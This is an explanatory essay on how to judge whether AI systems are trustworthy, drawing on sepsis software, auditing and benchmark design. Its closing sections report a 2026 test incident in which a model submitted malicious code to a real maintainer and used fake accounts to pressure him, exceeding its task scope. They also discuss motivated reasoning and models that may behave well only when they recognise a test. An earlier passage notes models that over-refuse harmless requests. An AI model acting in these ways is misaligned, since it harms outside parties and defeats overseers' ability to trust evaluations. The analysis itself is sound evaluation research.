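Thomas Metzinger criticized the European guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019, days after helping to produce them. He called trustworthy AI "a marketing narrative invented by industry, a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers". He argued that only people can be trustworthy, and that robust AI would help an untrustworthy company or government behave unethically more effectively. He said the group that produced the guidelines had 52 members, few of them ethicists and many from industry. He had helped it draft "red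 lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. Other members objected, and the final text contained only "critical concerns". He still thought the guidelines were the best available anywhere.

His account is good evidence of how the group reached its compromise, since he was there. He also feared that companies would use ethics guidelines to put off binding law. The record on this is mixed. The EU did pass a binding law that bans some forms of social scoring, but it exempts military uses and its high-risk rules are late. His argument about machines repeats the sceptics' argument, and the group had already conceded part of it in its glossary. The point about untrustworthy owners does not depend on that argument. A hospital could use fair, accurate and well-documented software to find the patients it would be cheapest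 to neglect, and checking most of the items in the table would not reveal this.

The philosopher Karoline Reinhardt compares how AI ethics guidelines use "trustworthiness" and argues that the word is overloaded and risks becoming a buzzword that researchers cannot turn into a working concept. Some guidelines make trust a central principle, while others barely mention it. If "trustworthy" covers privacy, fairness, safety, the environment and everything else we might want from AI, then calling software trustworthy means little more than calling it good. The example with ε supports her, because the word did not help decide how much privacy to give up for accuracy.

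A vague word sometimes helps people work together. The sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of science James Griesemer described this kind of cooperation in a 1989 study of a natural history museum in California. Zoologists, amateur collectors and trappers wanted the same specimens for different purposes, and they cooperated without agreeing on what the specimens meant. "Trustworthy AI" may work in a similar way. *The epistemologies of trust*, a paper from George Washington University, describes four worldviews behind the different uses of the term, and a definition that suited only one of them could drive away people who hold the others. If a hospital holds a meeting about whether its sepsis software is trustworthy, an engineer may come to discuss detection rates, a lawyer to discuss records, and a nurse to discuss false alarms at night, whereas a meeting about "robustness" might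 attract only the engineer.

The benefit of a vague term depends on who takes part in the discussion and who is heard. Everyone may be let in, and the term may still end up with the meaning that engineers give it. Mehrotra and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed papers from AIES and FAccT, two leading conferences on AI ethics, where one would expect a broad view. They found that researchers concentrated on technical attributes and gave less attention to the social setting, and that the meaning of trustworthiness is shaped by those with the power to define it.

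Vagueness also stops being useful when someone has to sign a contract. The hospital's committee can first agree that it wants trustworthy software, but before buying any, it has to write down a minimum detection rate for older patients, a value of ε, and the name of the person responsible for a missed case.

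## When is someone justified in believing that an AI system is trustworthy?

Once the hospital has specified what its sepsis software must do, someone has to test whether the software does it. The doctor on the ward has no time to run those tests. She may still believe that the software is trustworthy, and be right, even though her reasons have nothing to do with how well it works.

### Trust that follows the software

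Jacovi and colleagues call trust in an AI model warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes that trust. Their test is to imagine making the model better or worse at what a person trusts it to do. If that would change how much the person trusts the model, the trust is warranted; otherwise it is unwarranted.

Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a polished interface. A company with a large budget is likely to build both an accurate model and an attractive interface, but the interface does not make the model accurate. If a user trusts the model because of its interface, an engineer could ruin the model's predictions without affecting her trust. They also cite a real case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without making the doctors significantly more accurate.

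It follows that a trustworthy system can receive unwarranted trust, as it would from a doctor whom a brochure had persuaded. Nothing will betray her trust as long as the software works. Some researchers call warranted trust "calibrated". The two come apart, though, if calibrated trust is trust whose level matches the system's trustworthiness, whatever caused it. Suppose the software detects 86% of sepsis cases, and a bad update then reduces this to 70%:

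| What the doctor goes by | Rate she expects before the update | Rate she expects after it | Warranted? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The polished screens | 86% | 86% | No | Only before the update |
| The hospital's monthly results, read too optimistically | 95% | 79% | Yes | No |
| The hospital's monthly results, read correctly | 86% | 70% | Yes | Yes |

The doctor who relies on the screens is exactly right until the update and badly wrong afterwards. The optimist notices the change, although her estimate is off by nine points both before and after it.

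Whether the doctor's trust is warranted in this sense depends on what caused it, and she may be mistaken about the cause. She could sincerely say that she trusts the software because of its results when it was the screens that persuaded her. To decide whether she is justified, we have to look at her evidence.

### Reasoning and results

Jacovi and colleagues describe two sources of warranted trust. The first, which they call intrinsic, is the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its decisions, and that reasoning has to match her existing idea of good reasoning. For example, if she thinks the number of commas in a text is irrelevant to a decision, she will want to see that commas don't affect the model's output. A patient who knows nothing about sepsis gains no intrinsic trust from reading even a very simple model, because he cannot tell whether its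 criteria are sensible.

This source can mislead users whose idea of good reasoning is wrong. A doctor who thinks septic patients always have a fever would approve of software that ignored patients without one, even though some older patients with sepsis never develop a fever. She might also reject a model that had found a real pattern she had never heard of. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (2025) models explanation as a search through networks of knowledge, and finds that it can fail even if the explainer knows everything, communicates perfectly and wants what the listener wants. Explainers who know more may find it harder to explain their insights. If AI systems come to know much more than their users, people may have to judge them mostly by their results.

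Extrinsic trust is based on a system's results, and Jacovi and colleagues list three kinds of evidence for it: an expert's judgement, data from the system's actual use, and test sets, which are cases with known answers. Data from use are realistic, but nobody controls which cases turn up, and the right answers may never be known. A test set can be designed to check one contract, such as equal detection across ethnic groups, but its cases may not resemble those seen on a hospital ward.

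All such evidence is only as good as the evaluation behind it. The test cases must be representative and correctly labeled, conditions must not have changed much since the test, and the score must measure what the contract specifies. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis model whose evaluation fell short on these points.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells patient record software to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that calculates a sepsis score for each patient every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters in three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

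In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, in 7% of which the patient developed sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported. An AUC of 0.63 means that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63% chance of getting a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would give 50%, and a perfect model would give 100%.

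*Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, a 2026 review, reports that the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In 1,000 typical stays, 70 patients would have sepsis. The model would flag about 190 patients, including 23 of the 70 with sepsis, and miss the other 47.

Epic replied that a higher alert threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. But a higher threshold would also have missed more sepsis cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

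In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. They did not accuse Epic of miscalculating, so Epic may have correctly measured how well its model predicted those codes rather than what doctors needed to know. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's predictions may partly have reflected that suspicion.

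Results also varied a great deal between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a later study, which found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions. A hospital that had not tested the model locally therefore could not know whether it was fairly good or useless there.

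That was the first version. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second, which Epic released in November 2022. Hospitals train it on their own patients, and it uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. On the same patients, the first version scored between 0.65 and 0.84.

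The new version still produces many false alarms. When Wong, Currey and colleagues set the threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a patient with a score of 20 would have set off an alert in Michigan but not at Emory.

The good AUCs were also calculated without some patients. The new version gives no usable score in the first hour until a blood count is available, which excluded 30% of sepsis cases from the analysis in Michigan. The researchers also identified sepsis partly from orders for cultures and antibiotics, so a case that nobody recognised or treated would not have counted as a miss.

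According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one. If staff at the organisations using the old version trust it as much as they did before 2021, bad results have not affected their trust, which suggests that good results did not cause it. But an organisation can use a model without trusting it. Some may have tested the old version and found that it works for their patients, and others may be waiting for the money to replace it.

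### What certifies the explainer?

The first Epic model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs to produce a score. A person can read such a model if its owner allows it, but Epic's was proprietary. A hospital that could read the inputs might have noticed that they included antibiotics before using the model on any patient. This is a good argument for transparency, the attempt to justify belief in a system's outputs by showing how it works.

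Durán and Pozzi describe the philosopher Kathleen Creel's three levels of transparency: knowing how an algorithm works as a whole, how the code implements it, and how it ran on a particular occasion. Nobody can fully follow a large neural network at any of these levels, so developers often use a second program to explain it.

One such program reports how much each input influenced a decision. Durán and Pozzi cite its inventors' example of a model that classified a 23-year-old man from Vietnam as having a low income. This was surprising because he had $14,000 in capital gains, and only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 fall into the low-income group. The program reported that the main influences were his marital status, relationship and education, though one might have suspected his country of origin.

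But the report is reassuring only if the explaining program is accurate. It might be biased or miss an important mechanism, or a bank might have chosen it because its reports favour the bank. We could use a third program to check the second, but the same doubt would apply to the third. Durán and Pozzi see two ways to stop this regress. We can keep adding programs until we reach one simple enough for people to check, which may take so many steps that the exercise becomes useless. Or we can accept one of the programs without checking it, but then transparency has not justified our belief.

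The regress does not affect models that people can read directly, as they could have read Epic's first one. Testing the explainer is a third way to stop it. If the report attributes the result to the man's marital status, an engineer can change only that input and see whether the model's output changes. This needs no further explainer, but it means that we believe the explanation because of its results, so this kind of transparency depends on extrinsic evidence.

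Durán and Pozzi also object that seeing how a system reached its answer does not tell us whether the answer is right. Suppose we learn that a program classified a mole as melanoma because it was asymmetrical and more than 6 millimetres across. We then know why the program classified it that way, but not whether it is a melanoma. *Justifiability and AI* draws on a related distinction in the philosophy of action, between the reasons that moved someone to act and the reasons that make the act a good one. An explanation of the program's output gives reasons of the first kind, but a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to know whether there are good reasons to have it.

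Transparency is more useful for identifying untrustworthy AI systems than for confirming that a system is trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi discuss a neural network that sorted photographs of faces into criminals and non-criminals, with a reported accuracy of about 95%. A judge who learns that the network relies on features such as the curve of the mouth has enough reason to ignore it. If she learned that another program relied on previous convictions, she would still need to know how often it was wrong before trusting it.

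### Justification without opening the box

Computational reliabilism is the view that people can be justified in believing a system's outputs without seeing how it works, provided that the system is a reliable process. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and Durán and Karin Jongsma applied it to medical AI in 2021. A reliable algorithm, on this view, produces outputs of scientific value more often than not. People find out whether an algorithm is reliable from three kinds of indicator:

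- **Technical performance:** how well developers collected the data, built the system and tested it, and whether their tests suit its purpose.
- **Scientific practice:** how far the system draws on established theories and findings, for instance because its developers trained it on reputable medical research.
- **Acceptance through debate:** whether the system's outputs have survived criticism, replication and independent testing.

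Durán and Pozzi illustrate the last two with BenevolentAI, a drug discovery system that draws on the scientific literature. It identified baricitinib as a promising treatment for the effects of COVID-19. Other researchers then warned that the drug could increase herpes infections in some patients, and the team using BenevolentAI agreed to be cautious about recommending it for those patients. The objection made it easier to justify recommending the drug for other patients, although nobody had learned anything new about how the system worked.

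Being right more often than not is a low standard for medicine. Durán and Pozzi imagine a generally reliable program for diagnosing cancer that tells one patient with cancer that he is healthy. The program still counts as reliable, and it is unclear whether doctors are entitled to keep using it as before. The problem is worse for rare conditions. At the University of Michigan, where 7% of hospital stays involved sepsis, a program that never gave an alert would have been right about 93% of stays. A reliabilist can reply that such a program has no scientific value, but then we need to know how reliable a system is at each task that matters, such as catching sepsis in older patients, and the general definition does not specify those tasks.

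Durán and Pozzi also warn of a "tyranny of the few". People usually have only some of the relevant indicators, and these can influence their judgement too much. Before 2021, a hospital considering Epic's model could see the vendor's test results and find out that hundreds of other hospitals used it. That widespread use would be weak evidence of acceptance through debate if most of those hospitals had adopted the model without testing it. Durán and Pozzi do not know how many indicators would be enough. They consider the independence of the indicators' sources a strength of the view, though the Epic case suggests that someone has to check that independence.

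Believing an output is also different from acting on it, as the Montreal AI Ethics Institute notes in its summary of Durán and Jongsma's paper. A doctor may be justified in believing that her patient probably has sepsis but still want to examine him before giving him a strong antibiotic, because the treatment has its own risks.

### The reliability of the person judging

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) develops an account in which people are justified in believing that a system is trustworthy only if the process by which they judge it is reliable. The account is about credences, which are beliefs held with a degree of confidence between 0 and 1. For instance, the doctor may be 0.8 confident that her software is trustworthy.

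To say when a credence is correct, Ferrario supposes that a vendor installs many copies of a system and sets a minimum level of trustworthiness for them. At any later time *t* there is an objective probability, *r*(*t*), that a copy still meets that minimum. The doctor's credence *c*(*t*) is exactly right, or "vindicated", if it equals *r*(*t*). Since that is a lot to ask, Ferrario allows a margin ε:

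|*c*(*t*) − *r*(*t*)| ≤ ε

A credence is justified if a reliable process of assessment caused it, meaning one that tends to produce credences within the margin. Suppose *r* falls over three years because the patients change, and compare a doctor who reads the vendor's brochure with one who reads the hospital's yearly audit:

| Year | Objective probability | Brochure reader's credence | Audit reader's credence |
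|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

With ε = 0.1, the audit reader is within the margin every year and the brochure reader only once. One of Ferrario's measures of a process's reliability is the average of 1 − |*c* − *r*|, divided by 1 + ε. This gives 0.61 for the brochure and 0.85 for the audit, out of a maximum of 0.91. In the first year, only the audit reader is justified, even though the brochure reader is exactly right and the audit reader is slightly wrong.

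This account fits the question better than computational reliabilism because it covers everything that goes into a system's trustworthiness, including the accuracy of its outputs, and allows for change over time. The main difficulty is that nobody knows *r*. Ferrario suggests that researchers could estimate it from a system's history of retraining, malfunctions and past measurements. The doctor could also be justified without being able to tell that she is. Ferrario accepts that the account shares such limits with other theories that make justification depend on facts outside a person's view.

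### Baron, Fan and Robertson on unexplainable systems

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that the kinds of trust that suit AI do not require anyone to be able to explain the system. Baron accepts that some other kinds plausibly do, but argues that they are the wrong kinds to have in AI.

Baron set out the reasoning in *AI, reliability and trust* (2025), an episode of the Australian radio programme Philosopher's Zone. If I trust you to feed my cat out of goodwill, I need some idea of why you are doing it. Baron agrees with the sceptics that it is a mistake to trust AI systems in that way. But Nguyen's unquestioning trust and Nickel's discretionary authority do suit AI systems, and for these it is enough to know that the systems work. Baron imagines that you find an alien device in a field and it turns out to be very good at suggesting recipes you like. After using it for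 long enough, you could reasonably rely on it even if nobody could ever explain it, although an explanation would help.

In *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness*, Ning Fan replied to Baron that opaque AI systems are not appropriate objects of trust. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, answers that Baron's case is stronger than Fan allows, provided that the trust is based on enough past experience of the right kind.

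Robertson seems right about the principle, but a sound inductive basis is harder to get for sepsis software than for the alien device. You can judge a recipe by eating the meal, a bad one does little harm, and your tastes change slowly. But a doctor who treats a patient after an alert may never learn whether the patient would have developed sepsis. The patients may also differ from those in last year's test, and Epic's first model shows how much that can matter. A hospital could learn from an explanation that old results no longer apply, for instance because the software relies on a laboratory test the hospital has stopped using. It could also learn this from regular new tests, although perhaps only after some patients had come to harm. Explanations are therefore not strictly necessary, but a hospital needs them more if it tests the software less.

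Past results are even weaker evidence that the overnight agent is trustworthy, because it might behave well only when someone is likely to check. Evidence about how it makes decisions would then matter much more than it does for a recipe device.

### Taking an auditor's word

The elderly man with the chest infection cannot read the software, test it or judge the statistics. Most doctors are in nearly the same position because, as Ferrario points out, users cannot run thousands of security tests before making a decision. They depend on certificates and other people's assessments.

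Jacovi and colleagues count an expert's opinion as a source of extrinsic trust in a system, and add that whether the expert deserves trust is a question about trust between people. A patient who knows nothing about a piece of software can have warranted trust in it because an expert audited it, provided that the auditor would have failed the software if it had been worse, and that the patient would then have trusted it less.

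A certificate is stronger evidence that software is good when bad software rarely gets one. Suppose half the sepsis products on the market are good, and an auditor passes 95% of the good ones.

- If the auditor also passes 10% of the bad ones, a product that passes has a 90% chance of being good (0.475 ÷ 0.525).
- If the auditor passes 60% of the bad ones, the chance is only 61% (0.475 ÷ 0.775).
- If the auditor passes everything, the certificate tells him nothing, and the chance is still 50%.

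Laypeople cannot calculate this, but they can sometimes find out who pays the auditor, whether the auditor has ever refused anyone a certificate, when the audit took place, and whether it included patients like them. If nobody will answer, they have little reason to give the certificate much weight. The number of other hospitals that use the software is a poor substitute for those answers, as the first Epic model showed.

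Some philosophers of science doubt that an auditor can properly vouch for an opaque system. Koskinen, in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, argues that scientists manage their dependence on one another through trust between people who can take responsibility for their work. Like Ryan, she thinks people can rely on AI systems but not trust them, and she adds that they rely on opaque ones blindly. According to Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, her argument requires someone to be able to explain, on request, the criteria behind individual classifications. Peters thinks this requirement is too demanding, and that people can take appropriate responsibility for a system they do not fully understand.

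Peters seems right in the auditor's case. An auditor who has tested the software on 5,000 of the hospital's own patients can take responsibility for that test and report who the patients were, who decided which of them had sepsis, and how many cases the software missed. If she is independent and the test is recent, the patient is justified in believing that the software catches about the same share of cases as it did in her test, but not that it is trustworthy in matters she did not test, such as keeping his records private. Her audit also doesn't explain why the software gave no alert for him, so Koskinen's demand for an explanation still applies to that question.

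## How is an AI system's trustworthiness measured?

An auditor can test sepsis software by checking its alerts against which patients turned out to have sepsis. The overnight agent is harder to test because it runs on a large language model, and the same model might answer a doctor's question about potassium, write computer code or decide whom to page. Researchers test such models with benchmarks, sets of tasks with rules for scoring the results. A good benchmark score is one of the extrinsic reasons for trust that Jacovi and colleagues describe, but only if the benchmark measures what the hospital cares about.

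### From a concept to a score

To build a trustworthiness benchmark, researchers divide the concept into dimensions such as privacy and fairness, choose tasks to represent each one, and convert the model's answers into numbers. Boxin Wang and colleagues did this in DecodingTrust (2023), one of the first large benchmarks of its kind. They chose eight dimensions: toxicity, stereotypes, privacy, fairness, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. They measured toxicity roughly as follows:

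1. Give the model the opening of a text and have it write 25 different continuations.
2. Have a separate program rate how toxic each continuation is, from 0 to 1.
3. Keep the highest rating for each opening.
4. Average those highest ratings over all the openings.

A model's toxicity can reasonably be measured in different ways. If 4% of its continuations are toxic, an average over all of them reflects the typical answer and makes the model look nearly clean. But there is a 64% chance that at least one continuation in 25 is toxic, which is closer to what a frequent user will eventually see. The score also depends on the program that rates the continuations. If that program labels harmless slang as abuse, the model's score will be worse than it should be.

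Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy than the older GPT-3.5 on standard tests. But GPT-4 was easier to mislead with prompts written to get around its rules, possibly because it followed instructions more precisely.

TrustLLM (2024), by Yue Huang, Lichao Sun and colleagues, tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. It set out eight principles of trustworthiness but tested only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. The other two, transparency and accountability, are hard to test by questioning a model because they depend largely on the developer. Some models scored well on safety partly because they refused too many requests, including harmless ones.

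The models in both studies are now obsolete, and the questions are dated too. Once a benchmark is public, its questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then repeat answers they have seen. Mehrotra and colleagues list this overlap among the common pitfalls in evaluating trustworthy machine learning. TrustGen (2025), a successor to TrustLLM by some of the same researchers, generates new test cases and varies their wording. Other testers keep their questions secret. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares language models, announced in October that 60% of its Intelligence Index now depends on private questions or answers. Some of the newest tests also give a model a long task and record what it does. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, did this in 2026 with 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises.

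### What does a single score mean?

Suppose a vendor tests two overnight agents on six dimensions of trustworthiness. The first scores 80 on every dimension, while the second scores 95 on five and 5 on the sixth, privacy. Both average 80, but the second protects privacy too poorly for any hospital to use.

An average gives a point of fairness the same weight as a point of privacy, and it lets a high score on one make up for a low score on the other. NIST's view that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristics suggests using the lowest score instead. That would be 80 for the first agent and 5 for the second. This works better for the hospital, but it still assumes that the scales are comparable. A score of 80 on a privacy test might mean one leak in five attempts, while 80 on a fairness test might mean a small gap between two groups of patients.

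Some benchmarks prevent this kind of compensation within a single task. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, one of the nine tests in its index gives a model no credit for a task in which it violates a guardrail, even if it finishes the task. An agent that paged the right deputy but also sent her the wrong patient's records would get zero for that night. But the index then averages over tasks, so an agent that did this on 3% of nights would lose only about 3% of its score on that test.

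A more basic problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. One way to check it is to look closely at what the test has the model do. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, use the Trust Game from behavioural economics. Player A sends some amount *x* out of $10 to player B, the experimenter triples it, and B returns an amount *y*. Yan and colleagues define trustworthiness as the share that B returns:

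*r* = *y* / 3*x*

If A sends $5, B receives $15, and returning $6 gives B a trustworthiness of 0.4. People return about 37% on average.

Yan and colleagues gave a model five past exchanges and had it predict what share the next player B would return. They used the prediction to simulate five new exchanges, gave the model those, and repeated this 30 times. Because the model gets only five exchanges at a time, the starting numbers gradually lose their influence and the predictions settle around what the model predicts by default. Of 20 models, GPT-4.1 came closest to the human pattern.

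The model is predicting what someone else will do, so the result describes its expectations of others more directly than its own trustworthiness. Yan and colleagues therefore also had GPT-4.1 play as B and compared its choices with what a statistical model predicted from those expectations. The correlation was 0.82, but it was already 0.79 when the statistical model assumed nothing about B in advance, so most of the agreement came from the one past exchange GPT-4.1 had just seen. Using the expectations did reduce the typical error by about a quarter.

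Another check is whether a test agrees with other tests of the same thing. Models that were closer to the human pattern in the Trust Game tended to produce riskier output on a separate safety benchmark. Both tests may be sound, but a hospital should not take a human-like result in the game as a sign that an agent is safe, and the agent's work would not involve splitting money anyway.

It is hard to validate a measure when researchers disagree about the concept. Mehrotra and colleagues narrowed 235 conference papers that used the word "trustworthiness" to 43, using criteria that excluded surveys and papers that discussed the need for trustworthiness without defining, measuring or modelling it. When three members of the team independently classified a quarter of the papers, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. That is decent agreement, but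 the three were specialists using a shared coding scheme.

### Rankings depend on the contract

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranks OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second among the models the firm had tested by mid-November, with about 62 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 50 in October. But Argon ranks higher for a hospital that wants an agent to admit when it does not know something. On a test of 3,000 factual questions, GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. Argon guessed on 4%, according to the firm's October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

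The overall ranking hardly reflects this because avoiding guesses makes up only 5% of the index, so a difference of 55 percentage points in guessing moves the total by less than 3 points. That weight is sensible for an index of capability, and Artificial Analysis does not present the index as a measure of trustworthiness.

The guessing rate needs careful reading too. It is a share of the questions a model did not get right, so it leaves out how much the model knows. A model that declined every question would have a perfect rate of 0%. Suppose one model knows 600 answers out of 1,000 and guesses like GPT-6.2 Astra, while another knows 450 and guesses like Argon. (The two rates are real, but the numbers of correct answers are invented.)

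| Result per 1,000 questions | Guesses on 59% of what it does not know | Guesses on 4% of what it does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 600 | 450 |
| Wrong answers | 236 | 22 |
| Questions declined | 164 | 528 |

If a wrong answer does *c* times as much harm as a correct one does good, the net value of the first model is 600 − 236*c* and that of the second is 450 − 22*c*. The two are equal when *c* is about 0.7, and the second is better when *c* is higher. A doctor who wants ideas for a diagnosis and will check each one loses little from a wrong idea, so she should prefer the first model. If she asks for the maximum dose of a drug and won't check the answer, a wrong answer does far more harm than a correct one does good, so she should prefer the second.

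The models had to answer these questions from memory. An agent that can look things up in the hospital's drug database may guess much less, but it may guess just as often when the database is down. The hospital would have to test its own agent to find out.

### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose the vendor has testers pose as relatives and ask the overnight agent for a patient's results without permission. They do this 1,000 times, and the agent refuses every time. The hospital group expects a million such requests over the next few years and wants to know how many leaks to plan for.

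If the agent leaks with probability *p* on each request, and the tests are independent, the chance of *n* clean tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest *p* that the tests leave reasonably open, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n*

If an agent leaks nothing in a series of tests, the 95% upper bound on its leak rate is about three divided by the number of tests, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 1,000 tests without a leak, the bound is about 0.3%, so the results are compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 leaks in a million requests. A single leak in the 1,000 tests would raise the bound to about 4,700 per million. To show with the same confidence that the agent leaks less than once in a million requests, the vendor would need about three million tests without a leak.

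The calculation assumes the tests are independent. If the testers wrote only 20 situations and reworded each one 50 times, the agent's response might hardly depend on the wording. The vendor would then effectively have 20 tests rather than 1,000, and the bound would be about 14%.

It also assumes that the requests in use resemble the tests, which is harder to defend. The testers may all have been polite strangers, while some real relatives will know the patient's date of birth, claim to be a nurse on another ward or send a forged letter of consent. If 5% of real requests are of kinds that nobody tested, the clean tests provide no direct evidence about 50,000 requests in every million. People who want a patient's results will also keep trying until they find an approach that works, so difficult requests may become more common over time.

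Testers can respond by looking for failures, using the most persuasive forged letter they can write. A leak found this way shows that the agent can fail and gives the vendor something to fix. It doesn't show how often the agent will fail on the ward, so the hospital needs both kinds of test.

### What a model says about itself

Asking the agent whether it would ever show a patient's results to the wrong person is much easier than testing its behavior, but a good answer mostly shows that the agent knows the rule, because developers train models to give acceptable answers to questions like this. People can also know a rule without following it, so hospitals that want to know whether staff wash their hands send someone to watch.

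An incident in July 2026 shows how much a model's conduct can differ from its answers. UK AISI was testing whether Mythos 5, a model made by Anthropic, could retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated computer network. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test, and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the 43 test runs.

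During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined whether it would have stopped if it had known they were not. They took the summary the model was working from just before the attack and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it directly about the maintainer and the scope of its task.

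After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 31%.

Five other models, including two from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said this would harm real people. But the size of the gap depends on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, only three models, all Anthropic's, showed a clear gap. A hospital that relied on an agent's answers would therefore also depend on how someone had phrased the question.

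Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning". For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, though human programmers who use such assistants also keep such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on with its task. They suspect its training favoured finishing tasks, but acknowledge that their evidence is indirect because they do not know how Anthropic trained it.

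Anthropic was at least as critical, calling the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes of this and some earlier incidents included weak operational security, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The agreement between the two organisations is useful evidence, but they discussed their findings as they worked, and both had something at stake because Anthropic sells the model and AISI had set up the test that allowed the attack. AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for a separate review.

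Much of this analysis relies on the reasoning that models write out while they work, which is a form of self-report that Järviniemi and colleagues accept they cannot verify. It is still better evidence than an answer in an interview because researchers can compare it with what the model did next. If the overnight agent writes that it must protect a patient's privacy and then sends the patient's results to his brother, the hospital should judge the agent by what it sent.

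### Good scores for the wrong reasons

Järviniemi and colleagues also investigated whether the July incident was a one-off by giving eight models 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and examined the reasons the models gave when they held back.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave for holding back |
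|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult. A more capable model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead, so the two zeros should not count equally as evidence of trustworthiness. They are also not very informative about what either model can do. Even for Opus 5.5, if we treat the 100 exercises as independent tests, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 3% on the rate at which it would go ahead with the attack.

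The newer Anthropic models may also have done well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it reliably acts as its developers intend, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models considered this much more often. If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but misbehaves in 10% of the rest, its measured failure rate is 1%, whereas its failure rate on a ward, where there is no test to recognise, would be 10%.

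Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the later models are better aligned or better at spotting tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. AISI's caution seems right, because the failure rate fell and awareness of testing rose in the same models, and the published scores alone cannot separate the two explanations.

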